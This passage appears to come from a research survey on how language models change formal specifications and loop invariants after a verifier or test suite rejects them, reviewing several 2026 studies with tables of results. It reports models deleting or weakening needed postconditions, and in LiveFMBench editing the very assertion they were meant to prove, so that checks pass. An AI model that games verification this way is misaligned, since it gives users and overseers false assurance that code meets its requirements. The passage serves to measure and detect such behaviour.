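Each clause counts once per run. The combined result for several runs is the sum of their numerators divided by the sum of their denominators, so a run has no effect if its drafts contained nothing worth keeping or if the oracle never rejected anything. If a later round restores a lost clause, the record should note this, since the final specification is then as strong as before.

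Suppose a model submits `Max` with all four assertions but leaves out the third loop invariant. The verifier rejects A4, which is false for [-1], and A2, which it cannot prove without the missing invariant. The model then deletes A2, A3 and A4. The verifier accepts the method with A1 alone, and the repair loop ends.

| Clause | Does A1 alone imply it? | Valid? | Needed? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
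| A1: at least every element | Yes | Yes | Yes: excludes a program that returns the first element | Kept |
| A2: occurs in the array | No | Yes | Yes: excludes a program that returns the maximum plus one | Sacrifice |
| A3: at least the first element | Yes | Yes | No: A1 implies it | Harmless deletion |
| A4: positive | No | No | – | Correction |

The model deleted three of the four clauses, but only the deletion of A2 is a sacrifice. The rejected draft had two valid and needed clauses, A1 and A2, so the sacrifice rate is one in two. The mutant that returns the maximum plus one exposes this loss. On [2, 5] it returns 6, which satisfies A1 and A3 but violates A2. If the model had added the missing invariant and deleted only A3 and A4, it would still have deleted half of the clauses, but the sacrifice rate would be zero.

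The choice of mutants can also change the denominator. If the only mutated outputs for the input [2, 5] were 4 and 6, no mutant would violate A1 and satisfy A2. A1 would then look unneeded, and the rate would be one in one. This is why step 4 lets the solver search.

### Errors the record has to avoid

Comparing text would report losses where there are none. A model might merge A1 and A2 into one clause, or rewrite A2 as `m in a[..]`, which means the same. Because step 2 tests implication, rewording does not matter as long as the solver can prove the equivalence. There is some evidence that it can for small programs. In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) built a set of 118 reworded contracts for 45 textbook Dafny programs, keeping a rewording only if Dafny proved it equivalent to the original. They also discarded any whose postcondition Dafny could prove false, since a contradiction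 would make the proof of equivalence meaningless.

The preconditions in step 2 catch a model that keeps every clause but narrows the input, as when it keeps A4 and requires all elements to be positive. For [-1], the revised specification allows the result 7, which violates A2, and the result -5, which violates A1, so both clauses count as sacrifices. Some narrowing is legitimate, however. If a first draft of `Max` lacks the precondition that the array is not empty, the verifier will reject the read of `a[0]`, and adding the precondition is a correction. It does not count as a loss, because P* limits the comparison to inputs that the requirement covers.

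Solvers sometimes return no answer, and how those cases are counted can determine the result. Lahiri counts a failed proof on a mutated output as a rejection. He argues that the verifier has just proved the same postcondition for the right output, so the proof for a wrong one should differ only in a value. This is usually plausible, but quantifiers can make even a true statement hard to prove. To prove that 97 is prime, for example, the solver may have to try every smaller number. In the per-assertion record, counting an undecided query as a loss would inflate the sacrifice rate, and counting it as survival would hide losses. It is safer to record a loss only when there is a concrete input and result, and to report the rate as a range. If the query about A2 had no answer in the example above, the rate would lie between zero and one half.

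Some mutants are still correct. For example, changing `a[n] > m` to `a[n] >= m` in the loop of `Max` doesn't change the values the method returns. No valid specification can reject such an equivalent mutant, so including it lowers the measured strength of even a perfect specification. Le-Cong and colleagues filter these mutants out, and a manual check of 232 that remained found only three equivalent ones. In the per-assertion record, correct mutants matter mainly where a requirement allows several answers. In Lahiri's example, both [4, 5] and [5, 4] are right. If [5, 4] is treated as a wrong result, a clause that demands ascending order will appear useful for excluding it, and deleting the clause will look like a sacrifice. Step 3 prevents this error if the reference allows both answers, but not if the reference is a single implementation that returns [4, 5].

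The reference can also contain mistakes. Lahiri's check rejected a specification for computing cubes because someone had miscopied the cube of 5 in the tests as 25 instead of 125. An error like this makes a valid clause count as invalid, so the record would list the clause's deletion as a correction.

Whether a clause is needed depends on the other clauses, so two overlapping clauses can make each other look unneeded. If a draft states A2 twice in different words, neither copy is needed, and deleting both in one revision doesn't count as a sacrifice under the definition. Merging equivalent clauses before step 4 solves the simplest cases. For the rest, one can check whether the revised draft still implies all the old valid clauses taken together, and record a joint loss if it does not. The rate also depends on whether the model deletes clauses in the same revision or in separate ones. A model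 that deletes A1 and A3 together has lost one of two needed clauses. If it deletes A1, gets another rejection and then deletes A3, it has lost two of three, because A3 became needed once A1 was gone.

Even an accurate record shows only that a clause disappeared *after* a rejection. Language models sample their output, so a model that rewrites a specification may leave out a clause by chance. Estimating how often this happens requires a control loop that starts from the same drafts and runs for the same number of rounds, but gives feedback with no information about the verdict, such as a request for another version. If models lost 20% of the valid and needed clauses after rejections and 15% in the control, rejections would explain only about five percentage points of the loss. The comparison would show whether rejections make such deletions more frequent, but not which individual deletions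 they caused. Both loops need repeated runs. Misu and colleagues ran each agent once per task and note that single outcomes may vary for this reason.

### When there is no reference

Outside benchmarks, there is usually no reference specification, only a requirement in English. Amster and colleagues' tool, claimcheck, compares the specification with this requirement in two steps. One model translates the specification into plain English without seeing the requirement. Another model then judges whether the translation and the requirement express the same guarantee. They argue against giving both texts to a single model because, after reading "sort a list", it will tend to interpret the specification as describing sorting.

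For `Max` with A1 alone, the translation should be something like "the result is at least as large as every element of the array". Comparing this with the requirement "return the maximum of the array" makes the missing condition, that the result is an element of the array, easier to notice than it would be in code.

Amster and colleagues tested claimcheck on Dafny contracts and on theorem statements in three proof languages. The Dafny part has 362 pairs of a requirement and a contract. In 182 of them the two do not match, though the contract still passes the verifier. The matching pairs include the 118 reworded contracts, so a judge cannot do well just by noticing that someone edited a contract. The main score averages the share of matching pairs that the judge accepts and the share of mismatched pairs that it disputes. On Dafny, claimcheck scored 93.1, and a single model that saw the requirement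 and the contract together scored 84.0. The single model reached 88.9 when the researchers also gave it claimcheck's list of harmless rewordings and common errors, so part of the difference came from instructions.

Hiding the requirement from the translator helps. When the researchers let the translator see it, the share of mismatches that the judge caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points across the four languages. But the advantage of two steps depends on the judge. The researchers compared several judges using a variant that also showed them the specification, and the strongest judge did about as well in a single call with the list as in two steps.

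In a revision loop, one could run claimcheck on the draft before and after each rejection. A change from "matches" to "does not match" would suggest that the model removed a needed assertion to pass. But claimcheck gives one verdict for the whole specification, so a draft that was already faulty before the rejection could lose a needed clause without changing the verdict. A clause-by-clause comparison would be closer to the per-assertion record. Amster and colleagues mention Monty, an existing tool for Java assertions that compares its descriptions with the original in this way.

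False alarms are a more serious obstacle. On the Dafny pairs, claimcheck caught 94.5% of the mismatches and wrongly flagged 8.3% of the matching contracts. Suppose 50 of 1,000 revised specifications have lost a needed clause. At these rates the tool would flag about 47 of them and about 79 of the 950 faithful ones, so most of its warnings would be wrong. The rates could be worse in practice, since the benchmark consists of short, single contracts. A flagged specification is therefore a candidate for inspection, and proving that something is missing still requires a witness, such as the program that returns the maximum plus one.

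## What do models do to specifications when a formal verifier rejects them?

Observing whether a model removes a needed postcondition to pass a verifier requires tracking that postcondition from the rejected draft to the next one. Five studies from 2026 come close, but none tracks individual postconditions this way. They sort whole specifications into categories, count how many a model repaired, compare sets of loop invariants, or check whether an assertion from the prompt is still in the output, so their evidence is indirect.

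### Specifications for programs that may be wrong

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three models a programming problem in English and a C program. The models had to write a specification in ACSL, the annotation language that Frama-C checks, without knowing whether the program solved the problem.

If the program is wrong, a faithful specification must fail verification. For example, if the loop in `Max` stops one element early, the method returns 2 for [2, 5], and a sound verifier correctly rejects A1. Any specification that passes allows a wrong answer, because it allows what the faulty program returns.

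The benchmark has 1,403 programs for 500 contest problems. Of these programs, 500 are correct and 903 give wrong answers rather than crashing or running out of time. People wrote the original programs, and Wang and colleagues moved each one's input and output into the arguments and return value of a function so that pre- and postconditions could refer to them. The programs average 33 lines, and almost four in five contain a loop. The models were GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with their thinking modes off. A specification counted as verified only if Frama-C proved every obligation before a 30-second timeout.

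A specification can also fail on a wrong program for a bad reason, such as an invalid clause or a timeout. Wang and colleagues therefore compiled each specification into runtime checks and ran the program with them on up to 40 tests, starting with tests on which the program gives a wrong answer. A good specification should stop the wrong runs and let the right ones finish. Combined with Frama-C's verdict, the checks give five categories:

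| Category | Frama-C | Runtime checks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Fails | Accept less than 60% of wrong runs |
| Wrong | Fails | Accept at least 60% of wrong runs |
| Weak | Passes | Accept at least 60% of wrong runs and stop at most 10% of right runs |
| Misled | Passes | Accept less than 60% of wrong runs or stop more than 10% of right runs |
| Other | Either | Cannot run on enough tests, or time out too often |

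With a single prompt and no feedback, the models produced these specifications for the 903 incorrect programs:

| Model | Well-formed | Correct | Wrong | Misled | Weak | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 490 | 222 | 103 | 48 | 35 | 82 |
| GPT-5.5 | 727 | 235 | 156 | 27 | 6 | 303 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 513 | 219 | 109 | 36 | 33 | 116 |

Each model wrote a specification that counts as correct for only about a quarter of the programs. Frama-C accepted 83 wrong programs when GPT-5.4-mini wrote the specifications, 69 when DeepSeek-V4-Pro did and 33 when GPT-5.5 did.

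Wang and colleagues call a specification "misled" when it follows the faulty code. For the version of `Max` that stops early, a weak specification might consist of A2 alone, which the right answer also satisfies. A misled one might require the result to be the largest element *apart from the last*, which rules out 5, the right answer for [2, 5]. By the implication test, it is not a weakening of A1 and A2, because it rules out an answer that they allow.

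Misled specifications outnumbered weak ones by 111 to 74, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the main risk is both omission and alignment with the code's faults. The runtime checks are an unreliable basis for this comparison. Once Frama-C has proved that a program meets its specification, a check should stop a run only if the input violates the precondition, or if the proof and the execution treat the program differently. So a specification that copied the fault exactly would let every wrong run finish and would count as weak, while one whose precondition was too narrow could count as misled. Some of the 111 may therefore be weak in the sense used here.

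Analysts labelled 50 specifications per model by hand and reached similar totals for both categories, but they agreed only moderately with the automatic labels on individual specifications. Cohen's kappa was between 0.51 and 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The number of wrong programs that Frama-C accepted does not depend on how the specifications are divided between the two categories.

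The label "correct" is lenient too. A specification earns it if the proof fails and its checks stop more than 40% of the wrong runs, no matter how many right runs they stop, so `ensures false` would qualify. For complicated programs, a failed proof reveals little because Frama-C can prove hardly anything about them. When programs had nested loops, all 207 of GPT-5.5's well-formed specifications for incorrect programs failed, but only 5 of its 112 for correct programs passed.

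### What refinement changed

Even when the code is correct, a specification that copies it can be easier to verify than one based on the problem. One problem asks for the number of cells in a rhombus of order n, defined recursively as the rhombus of order n−1 plus all cells adjacent to it. The correct program returns 2n(n−1)+1. When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, it copied this formula into the postcondition, and Frama-C proved it immediately. When GPT-5.5 was also given the problem, it wrote a recursive definition and a lemma linking it to the formula. The proof failed because the lemma needs induction, which Frama-C's solvers could not carry out on their own. Across the three models, adding the problem text lowered the number of verified specifications for correct programs from 341 to 277 out of 1,500.

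In a repair loop, an easy fix for the recursive version is to replace it with the formula from the code. This does no harm here, but the same fix would also let a wrong formula pass the verifier.

Wang and colleagues designed a workflow called RULER to counter this tendency. The model first derives the pre- and postconditions from the problem text alone. It then uses the code as well to write the full specification, which Frama-C checks. A model acting as judge reads the result and decides whether to revise again. Earlier loops stop when verification succeeds, but RULER can also stop while verification still fails, if the judge considers the specification faithful. RULER therefore depends heavily on the judge's accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues found that when GPT-5.3-Codex judged its own Verus specifications, it approved 49 of 191 that had failed a concrete test.

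The next table compares a single prompt, RULER's two stages without repair, and the full workflow with up to three repair rounds. Each cell gives the number of successes, then the number of well-formed specifications. Success means that the specification passed if the program was correct, or was classified as "correct" if the program was incorrect.

| Model | Programs | Single prompt | Two stages | Two stages and repair |
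|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 500 correct | 73 of 269 | 66 of 262 | 88 of 356 |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 correct | 126 of 384 | 110 of 395 | 166 of 472 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 500 correct | 78 of 253 | 72 of 243 | 110 of 369 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 903 incorrect | 222 of 490 | 220 of 492 | 291 of 676 |
| GPT-5.5 | 903 incorrect | 235 of 727 | 256 of 727 | 251 of 846 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 903 incorrect | 219 of 513 | 204 of 476 | 257 of 683 |

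Repair raised the total number of successes on correct programs from 248 to 364. Wang and colleagues did not measure the strength of the specifications that passed, so the increase could have come from good repairs, from the removal of needed assertions, or from both.

On incorrect programs, successes rose from 680 to 799, but much of this probably came from repaired syntax. After repair, 510 more specifications were well-formed and only 119 more were correct. Among the well-formed ones, the share of correct specifications fell for every model, and from 40% to 36% overall. (The newly well-formed ones may belong to harder programs, which would lower the share even if repair had damaged nothing.)

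For GPT-5.5, the number of correct specifications fell from 256 to 251. Wang and colleagues take this as an example of how refinement can make a specification fit faulty code more closely. A difference of five programs out of 903 is too small to support that by itself, since a second run could easily reverse it. A more striking result is that GPT-5.5 produced 119 more well-formed specifications but no more correct ones.

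Round-by-round results would be more informative, but Wang and colleagues published them only as a plot. They report that more specifications became well-formed, but that wrong, misled and weak ones did not consistently become less common. GPT-5.5's share of correct specifications peaked after the first repair and then dropped.

A drop between rounds means that revision spoiled more correct specifications than it produced. For postconditions, this is the closest any of the five studies comes to showing a loss after a rejection. But a specification can stop being "correct" in several ways. If it became "weak" or "misled", it passed but became less faithful. If it became "wrong", it accepted more wrong runs than before and still failed. If it moved to "other", it may have lost nothing, because GPT-5.5 tends to write elaborate definitions that the runtime checks cannot handle.

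Despite these failures, GPT-5.5 could usually recognise a faulty program. Wang and colleagues also tested HoarePrompt, a method in which a model describes the program's states in plain English and then judges whether the program meets the requirement. With HoarePrompt, on a subset of 557 programs, GPT-5.5 recognised 94% of the incorrect ones and 88% of the correct ones. With RULER and repair, it succeeded on only 28% of the incorrect programs and 33% of the correct ones, by the table's definition of success.

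### Models that edit the assertion they have to prove

In the studies described so far, the models wrote their own postconditions. *LiveFMBench* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the model a fixed assertion in each of 630 C programs, and the model has to supply the loop invariants and other annotations that Frama-C needs to prove it. The assertion is usually in the middle of the code, but it serves the same purpose as a postcondition.

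Under direct prompting, the model returns the whole annotated program, so it can change the code or the assertion. Xu and colleagues compared the syntax tree of each returned program with the original and checked whether every original assertion was still present. The share of outputs that changed either one ranged from 9% for Qwen3-235B in thinking mode, on programs from before 2025, to 73% for Qwen3-32B without thinking, on programs collected in 2025.

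These rates count changes to the code as well as to assertions, so they do not show how often models altered an assertion. Some code changes were harmless, such as one published case in which a model turned a global variable into a macro. When Xu and colleagues excluded altered outputs, Llama 3.3 70B's first-attempt success rate on the 2025 programs fell from 3.56% to 0.25%, so 93% of its apparent successes had altered the code or an assertion. That share was 6% for Qwen3-235B in thinking mode on the older programs.

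In the published example of an altered assertion, the original required every element of an array to be 0. The model replaced it with

`a[i] == (i >> 16 > 250 ? 1 : 0)`

which allows (and in fact requires) the value 1 at very large indices. Xu and colleagues describe this as cheating, and the new assertion does look like a loosened clause. But the operation `i >> 16` divides i by 65,536 and rounds down, and the program only admits arrays with fewer than 100,000 elements. The result is therefore 0 or 1, never above 250, and the assertion still requires 0 at every index that the program can reach. An element with the value 1 would need an index above 16 million.

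The edit probably made the proof easier without weakening the specification for this program. Xu and colleagues explain that the model had failed to infer that the first loop could never assign a 1. With the new assertion, the verifier may not need to prove this. But if someone later raised the limit on the array's size, the two assertions would no longer be equivalent.

The example also came from a single prompt. The verifier had not rejected anything when the model changed the assertion, so the change isn't a sacrifice as defined here. The example shows that a model will edit an assertion it was supposed to prove, but not that a rejection makes this more likely.

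Xu and colleagues also ran AutoSpec, where errors in the assertions were much rarer. With five rounds of iteration on the verifier's feedback, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 57.5% of the 2025 programs, compared with 25.8% for five independent attempts. Rejections can lead to better annotations when the goal stays in place, although AutoSpec gets some of its passes by deleting clauses that fail.

### Weak specifications without a rejection

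A specification can be weak from the first attempt, so a weak final specification does not by itself show that a model weakened it. Wang and colleagues counted 74 weak and 111 misled specifications after a single prompt, from models that had received no feedback.

The agents that Agarwal and colleagues tested did receive feedback, but it gave them little reason to change a postcondition. The agents wrote Verus specifications for 581 programming problems and had no program to verify, so faulty code could not cause a rejection. Their checking command used three sample tests, all with valid inputs and correct outputs, so it could reveal that a specification was too strict but not that it was too permissive.

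Many final specifications were still too permissive. The table's first results column gives the share of problems for which the specification accepted every valid input and correct output in the hidden tests. The second gives the share for which it also rejected every invalid input and wrong output.

| Model | Accepts everything it should | Also rejects everything it should |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
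| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |

For GPT-5.3-Codex, the gap is almost 19 percentage points. In one problem, the task was to pair up numbers that have no common divisor above 1. GPT-5.3-Codex's postcondition only required that the two numbers in a pair not both be even, which allows (3, 6). In another problem, the task was to find four sticks that form a rectangle with the smallest possible ratio of squared perimeter to area. GPT-5.3-Codex required a rectangle but left out the condition that the ratio be minimal. Kimi K2.6 required only two pairs of equal lengths and didn't check that those sticks were in the input.

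Misunderstanding the problem does not explain most of these failures. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems that had a single correct answer and for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a faulty specification. The model solved 153 of them when asked for a Python program.

The scores cannot show whether an agent first wrote a missing condition and then removed it after a failed check, so the results are a baseline for weak pressure rather than no pressure.

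Chance variation between runs adds to the difficulty. Agarwal and colleagues ran GPT-5.3-Codex three times on all 581 problems. Its success rate stayed between 55.9% and 57.8%, but the set of problems it solved varied. It wrote a faithful specification at least once for 75.6% of the problems and in all three runs for only 34.8%. The control loop described earlier is meant to measure losses caused by this variation.

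### Clauses that the model cannot repair

Hardware engineers use assertions about a circuit's signals over time to specify what the circuit must do, for example that a register clears on the next clock edge after a reset. *From Language to Logic* (Mashnoor, Kamali and Azar, 2026) presents ProofLoop, a system in which an agent writes such assertions from an English description. JasperGold, a commercial formal verification tool, then tries to prove them. It labels each assertion as proven, falsified or undetermined, and returns a signal trace that violates each falsified one. The agent has three rounds to get its assertions accepted.

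Two thirds of the specifications succeeded in the first round. The agent corrected 59.3% of the syntax failures. Falsified assertions were much harder to repair. Only 20 of the 101 specifications that initially contained one fully recovered.

Mashnoor and colleagues do not report what happened to the falsified assertions in the other 81. The agent may have left them in place, deleted some, or replaced them with others that also failed. Even a full recovery does not show that the agent kept what the assertion was meant to guarantee, since the agent could have loosened the assertion until it held.

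Deleting a falsified assertion raises ProofLoop's main score, which is the share of a specification's assertions that JasperGold proves. For example, a specification with five proven assertions and one falsified one scores 83%, and deleting the falsified one raises this to 100%. ProofLoop does check that an assertion's trigger can occur, which catches a guard that is never true but would miss one that excludes only the cases where the assertion fails.

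Across 192 circuit designs, JasperGold proved 790 assertions from Qwen3.5-35B and falsified 260. For the smaller Mistral-Small-24B, it proved 419 and falsified 724. The number of falsified assertions suggests that the models did not simply delete whatever failed, since that would have left far fewer. They may still have deleted some assertions selectively, and both models are small compared with those that Wang and colleagues used.

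A falsified assertion also differs from a failed proof in Frama-C. JasperGold has found a run that violates the assertion, so the cause cannot be a missing invariant or a solver limit. If the circuit is right, the assertion is invalid and deleting it is, by definition, a correction. But the deletion can still leave the specification without a guarantee it should have. Suppose a model writes A1 for `Max` with `<` instead of `<=`. The clause is invalid because it requires the result to be larger than itself. The right repair is to change that one symbol. If the model deletes the clause instead, nothing requires the result to be the largest element, and the sacrifice rate defined earlier would not count this gap.

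Li and colleagues report the clearest cases of a model dropping a clause, though their clauses are loop invariants. In the example described earlier, ChatGPT-4o replaced a correct invariant with the goal after feedback that its invariants were correct but insufficient. Their tool, LORIS, gives more precise feedback. It asks the model to prove the failed condition step by step, and a separate session translates each step into a logical implication that a solver can check. Here the solver found that j > m does not imply j = m + 1. Given this error, the model added the missing bound and kept its correct invariants. This is only one example, but it suggests that vague feedback can lead a model to change correct clauses as well as faulty ones.

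Precise feedback did not always prevent the loss. In another program, the variable k stays 0 if a flag is set, and otherwise j = 2k + 2 holds throughout the loop. The model combined the two cases into one invariant:

(j = 2k + 2) ∨ (k = 0)

This is true, but the verifier cannot prove that a pass through the loop preserves it without knowing which case applies. The right repair is to make the invariant depend on the flag. Instead, the model either weakened the equation to a statement about remainders modulo 4 or deleted the invariant. The verifier could prove the weakened version, but that version was too weak to prove the assertion after the loop.

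Li and colleagues inspected the unsolved programs by hand and identified this kind of weakening as one of two main causes of failure, but they don't report how many failures it caused. The number may be small, because LORIS with GPT-4.1 solved 445 of 460 programs in at least one of five runs.

Because the assertion after the loop could not be changed, weakening the invariant only led to another rejection. The experiment does not show whether a model that had written the assertion itself would have weakened it too and passed verification.

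Li and colleagues also measured whether each revision brought the invariants closer to a correct set. They calculated the similarity of the two sets by comparing the text of their clauses and dividing the number of shared clauses by the number of distinct clauses across both sets. Averaged over five models, 73% of revisions increased this similarity, from 63% for GPT-4o-mini to 80% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The rest left it unchanged or lowered it.

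The similarity can rise even when a revision removes a correct clause, as can other scores for a whole set of clauses. For example, it rises if the revision replaces that clause with another correct one and also deletes a false clause.

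## What changes when the oracle is a test suite instead of a sound verifier?

A test suite can accept a false assertion, whereas a sound verifier can only err by rejecting a valid one. For example, suppose a suite for the `Max` method has two tests, one checking that [2, 5] gives 5 and the other that [7, 3, 4] gives 7. Both results are positive, so the suite accepts A4, the false claim that the maximum is always positive. It also accepts A1, A2 and A3. More tests could expose A4, but they would never make the suite reject a valid assertion, because a valid assertion holds for every correct output.

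A verifier rejects A4 because the array [-1] violates it. But it also rejects A2 if the third loop invariant is missing, even though the code does return an element of the array.

| Draft, with correct code | The two tests | Sound verifier |
|---|---|---|
| A1 and A2, with all invariants | Accept | Accepts |
| A1 and A2, without the third invariant | Accept | Rejects A2 |
| A1, A2 and A4, with all invariants | Accept | Rejects A4 |
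| A1 alone | Accept | Accepts |
| `ensures true` | Accept | Accepts |

The tests don't check loop invariants, so the missing one doesn't affect their results. In the last two rows, both oracles give the same result because neither rejects a specification for requiring too little.

### A prediction and its conditions

These errors suggest, but do not show, that models will remove more valid assertions when working in a loop with a verifier, and leave more invalid ones in the final specification when working in a loop with tests.

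If the recorded outputs are right, a test suite rejects a draft only when at least one clause is false, so the model can always pass by changing what is false. It may still delete a valid clause at the same time, for instance when a Python assertion joins several conditions with `and` and the error message doesn't identify the false one. A sound verifier, by contrast, can reject a draft in which every clause is valid. The model then has no false clause to correct, and if it deletes a needed clause to pass, the specification loses a valid requirement.

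The prediction would fail if the tests were wrong. For example, if someone recorded 4 as the maximum of [2, 5], the suite would reject both A1 and A2. A faulty program has the same effect if the loop checks assertions against the program's own output instead of recorded answers. Even when the tests and code are correct, a clause meant to express a correct guarantee can crash when it runs because it is badly written.

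The prediction about the verifier can also fail, because a verifier should rarely reject valid assertions in programs without loops or when the model supplies every invariant. Some test suites also include wrong outputs that the specification must reject. If a test presents 6 as a wrong answer for [2, 5], the specification fails that test once A2 is deleted.

### What gets through a test suite

A test suite can look thorough and still accept many faulty specifications. In *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026) gave 24 models English descriptions of 40 programs, with a few sample inputs and outputs. Each model had ten attempts at writing the pre- and postconditions as Python functions that return true or false. The researchers wrote 603 tests for the postconditions by hand, some with wrong outputs, and these tests exercised every branch of the programs. They then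 added another 1,662 tests by running a test generator on the programs and on mutants of them.

Of the postconditions from Claude 3.7 Sonnet that passed all the hand-written tests, 32 (9.6%) failed at least one of the new ones. The models received no feedback, so this result is about the oracle, not how models revise. The tests included wrong outputs, so a postcondition could fail because it was false or because it was too weak, and the 9.6% includes both.

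Prasetya and colleagues illustrate the two errors with the same requirement as `Max`, using a clause much like A4 and a postcondition that lacks A2. A suite must include a list of negative numbers to catch the first error and a wrong output to catch the second.

A single misunderstanding can make a postcondition both reject a correct output and accept a wrong one. One task was to find the string with the longest run of a repeated letter, or return None if there is none. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote postconditions that passed 93% of the tests but also counted repeated digits. If the list contains only "11", the right result is None, but these postconditions would reject None and accept "11". If no test had contained digits, they would have passed the whole suite.

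In *POSTCONDBENCH*, Zhang and Zhai (2026) studied 420 Python and Java methods from 121 open-source projects. They counted a set of postconditions as correct if it held throughout the project's own tests, and as complete if it also failed on every mutant of the method. Methods had 22 to 27 mutants on average. With one attempt per method, GPT-5 wrote correct sets in 48.3% of cases and complete ones in 25.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote correct sets more often (62.9%) but complete ones less often (20.7%).

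The models got no feedback here either, but the results indicate what a loop with tests would accept in its first round. If the loop stopped as soon as a set passed the tests, about half of GPT-5's accepted sets and two thirds of Claude's would miss at least one mutant and never be revised. "Complete" is a strict standard, however, since a set that misses one mutant out of 25 does not meet it.

Zhang and Zhai examined 50 cases in which a correct set of postconditions missed a mutant. In 78% of them, the postconditions constrained the return value too loosely, for example by checking only its type, a rough range or a few special cases. In another 16%, they left part of an object's state unconstrained.

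They also examined 50 sets that failed, and the causes weaken one assumption behind the prediction. Only 34% required behaviour that neither the code nor the documentation supports. In 54%, the model had misused the specification language. In many of the Java errors, the models applied `\old`, which refers to a value before the method ran, to variables that exist only afterwards. The intended guarantee may well be right in such a case, so a model that deletes the clause to pass the tests can lose a valid guarantee, at least when the notation is unfamiliar.

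A short guide to the notation raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's share of correct sets from 62.9% to 81.4%, but its share of complete sets only from 20.7% to 28.3%. Repairing syntax therefore increased passes much more than it increased strong specifications. Part of the rise may come from the input, because the starting figures are averages over three kinds of input and the guide was added to only one kind of prompt.

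### Loops that also penalise weakness

In some loops, the feedback tells the model when a specification is too weak. *SPECMIND* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses such a loop for Python functions. In the standard version, the model gets a yes or no on whether its postcondition holds on all tests, and another on whether it catches all mutants. Because the second answer penalises weak postconditions, the experiment doesn't show what a model would do with tests alone.

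Le and colleagues compared four methods with Llama 4 Scout on the benchmark that Endres and colleagues had used. The table gives the results for a target of catching 90% of the mutants. All methods except the first could make up to 12 attempts.

| Method | Hold on all tests | Mutants caught |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 73.3% | 36.0% |
| Independent attempts | 84.9% | 52.6% |
| Revise and resubmit | 98.7% | 85.8% |
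| Try out assertions before submitting | 99.4% | 89.6% |

Revision made the postconditions true more often and much stronger. The row for independent attempts is a rough control, since the model had as many chances but no feedback. But the prompts for the two revision methods also asked the model to reason before each answer, so feedback wasn't the only difference.

Given a yes-or-no signal, the model did not always find the missing clause. One function returns the largest number in a list that occurs at least as often as its own value, or -1 if there is none. When the model only revised and resubmitted, every assertion it wrote began with a clause that allowed -1, whatever the list contained. A function that always returns -1 would satisfy these assertions, as with the search method in Dafny's tutorial. The model used all 12 attempts without fixing this.

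When the model could try out assertions first, its fourth assertion failed. It then flagged its conditions as possibly insufficient or inaccurate, started again with a different approach, and wrote a postcondition that allowed -1 only when no number qualifies. In this one case, the rejection led to a stronger specification.

Showing the model concrete examples of what its postcondition misses may help more than a yes or no. With the fourth method, 23 functions had not reached the target after 12 attempts. For 22 of them, the model had a postcondition that held on all tests, and these postconditions caught 56.2% of the mutants on average. Le and colleagues then showed the model a mutant that its postcondition had missed and allowed four more attempts. The average rose to 85.1%, and 14 functions reached the target.

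Four more attempts alone would probably have produced some of this gain, and no group received only the extra attempts. But when the model saw missed mutants from the beginning, with the original limit of 12, nine of the hard functions reached the target. That makes it less likely that the extra attempts explain the whole gain.

Changes in score between submissions can't show whether the model dropped a needed clause. For 18 functions, the score fell to zero because the model submitted a false postcondition, which counts as catching nothing, and the score later recovered. The loop also returns the best submission instead of the last, so the final result would not show that a revision had dropped a needed clause.

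Catching mutants is also easier than catching real mistakes. Le and colleagues tested postconditions on 384 pairs of a correct and a buggy program from programming contests. With up to ten submissions, 95.6% of the postconditions held for the correct program, but only 39.6% also failed for the buggy one.

*Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes VeriSpecGen, a loop for writing Lean specifications. It splits an English description into short requirements, writes tests for each, and links every failed test to the requirements it covers. The model then repairs the affected clause instead of rewriting the whole specification. Some tests contain invalid inputs or wrong outputs that the specification must reject, so the feedback also penalises specifications that are too weak. In one example, a draft specification for finding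 the most frequent element of a list omitted the rule for ties and accepted a wrong answer for [1, 2]. The loop traced the failed test to that rule, and the model added it.

The researchers also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. The table gives scores on VERINA for a large and a small model. Every version that included revision allowed up to 25 rounds of it.

| Version | Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
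|---|---|---|
| No revision | 59.0 | 29.3 |
| Revision based on the model's own judgement | 72.2 | 27.0 |
| Revision based on plain test results | 73.8 | 20.9 |
| VeriSpecGen without adversarial tests | 81.0 | 48.9 |
| Full VeriSpecGen | 86.6 | 50.3 |

Using plain test results to revise failed attempts helped Claude Opus 4.5 but lowered the smaller Qwen3-Coder-30B's score by more than eight points compared with no revision.

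Wrong tests are one possible cause. A language model wrote the program that supplied the expected outputs, and any mistakes in that program would have pushed correct specifications towards the same mistakes. But full VeriSpecGen also relied on such a program and reached 50.3, so wrong outputs are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The model may also have been unable to tell which clause a failed test referred to, and so damaged correct clauses. That would be the accidental kind of loss described above. The score can't confirm this, because it doesn't distinguish a specification that became too weak from one that became too strict.

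The adversarial tests in the last two rows target drafts that already pass. A model tries to find an input or output that the draft handles wrongly, and if it finds one, the draft goes through another round of repair. This added 5.6 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 1.4 for Qwen3-Coder-30B.

### Loops that combine tests with a verifier

Tests can penalise weakness without any wrong outputs if a verifier checks them instead of running them. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* uses Dafny in this way. A test for `Max` would look like this:

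```
method TestMax() {
  var a := new int[] [2, 5];
  assert a[0] == 2 && a[1] == 5;
  var m := Max(a);
  assert m == 5;
}
```

When the program runs, the last line passes regardless of the specification, because the code returns 5. The Dafny verifier, however, treats the test like any other caller, so the proof of `m == 5` fails if the model deletes A2. The verifier also still rejects A4 when it checks the method's body.

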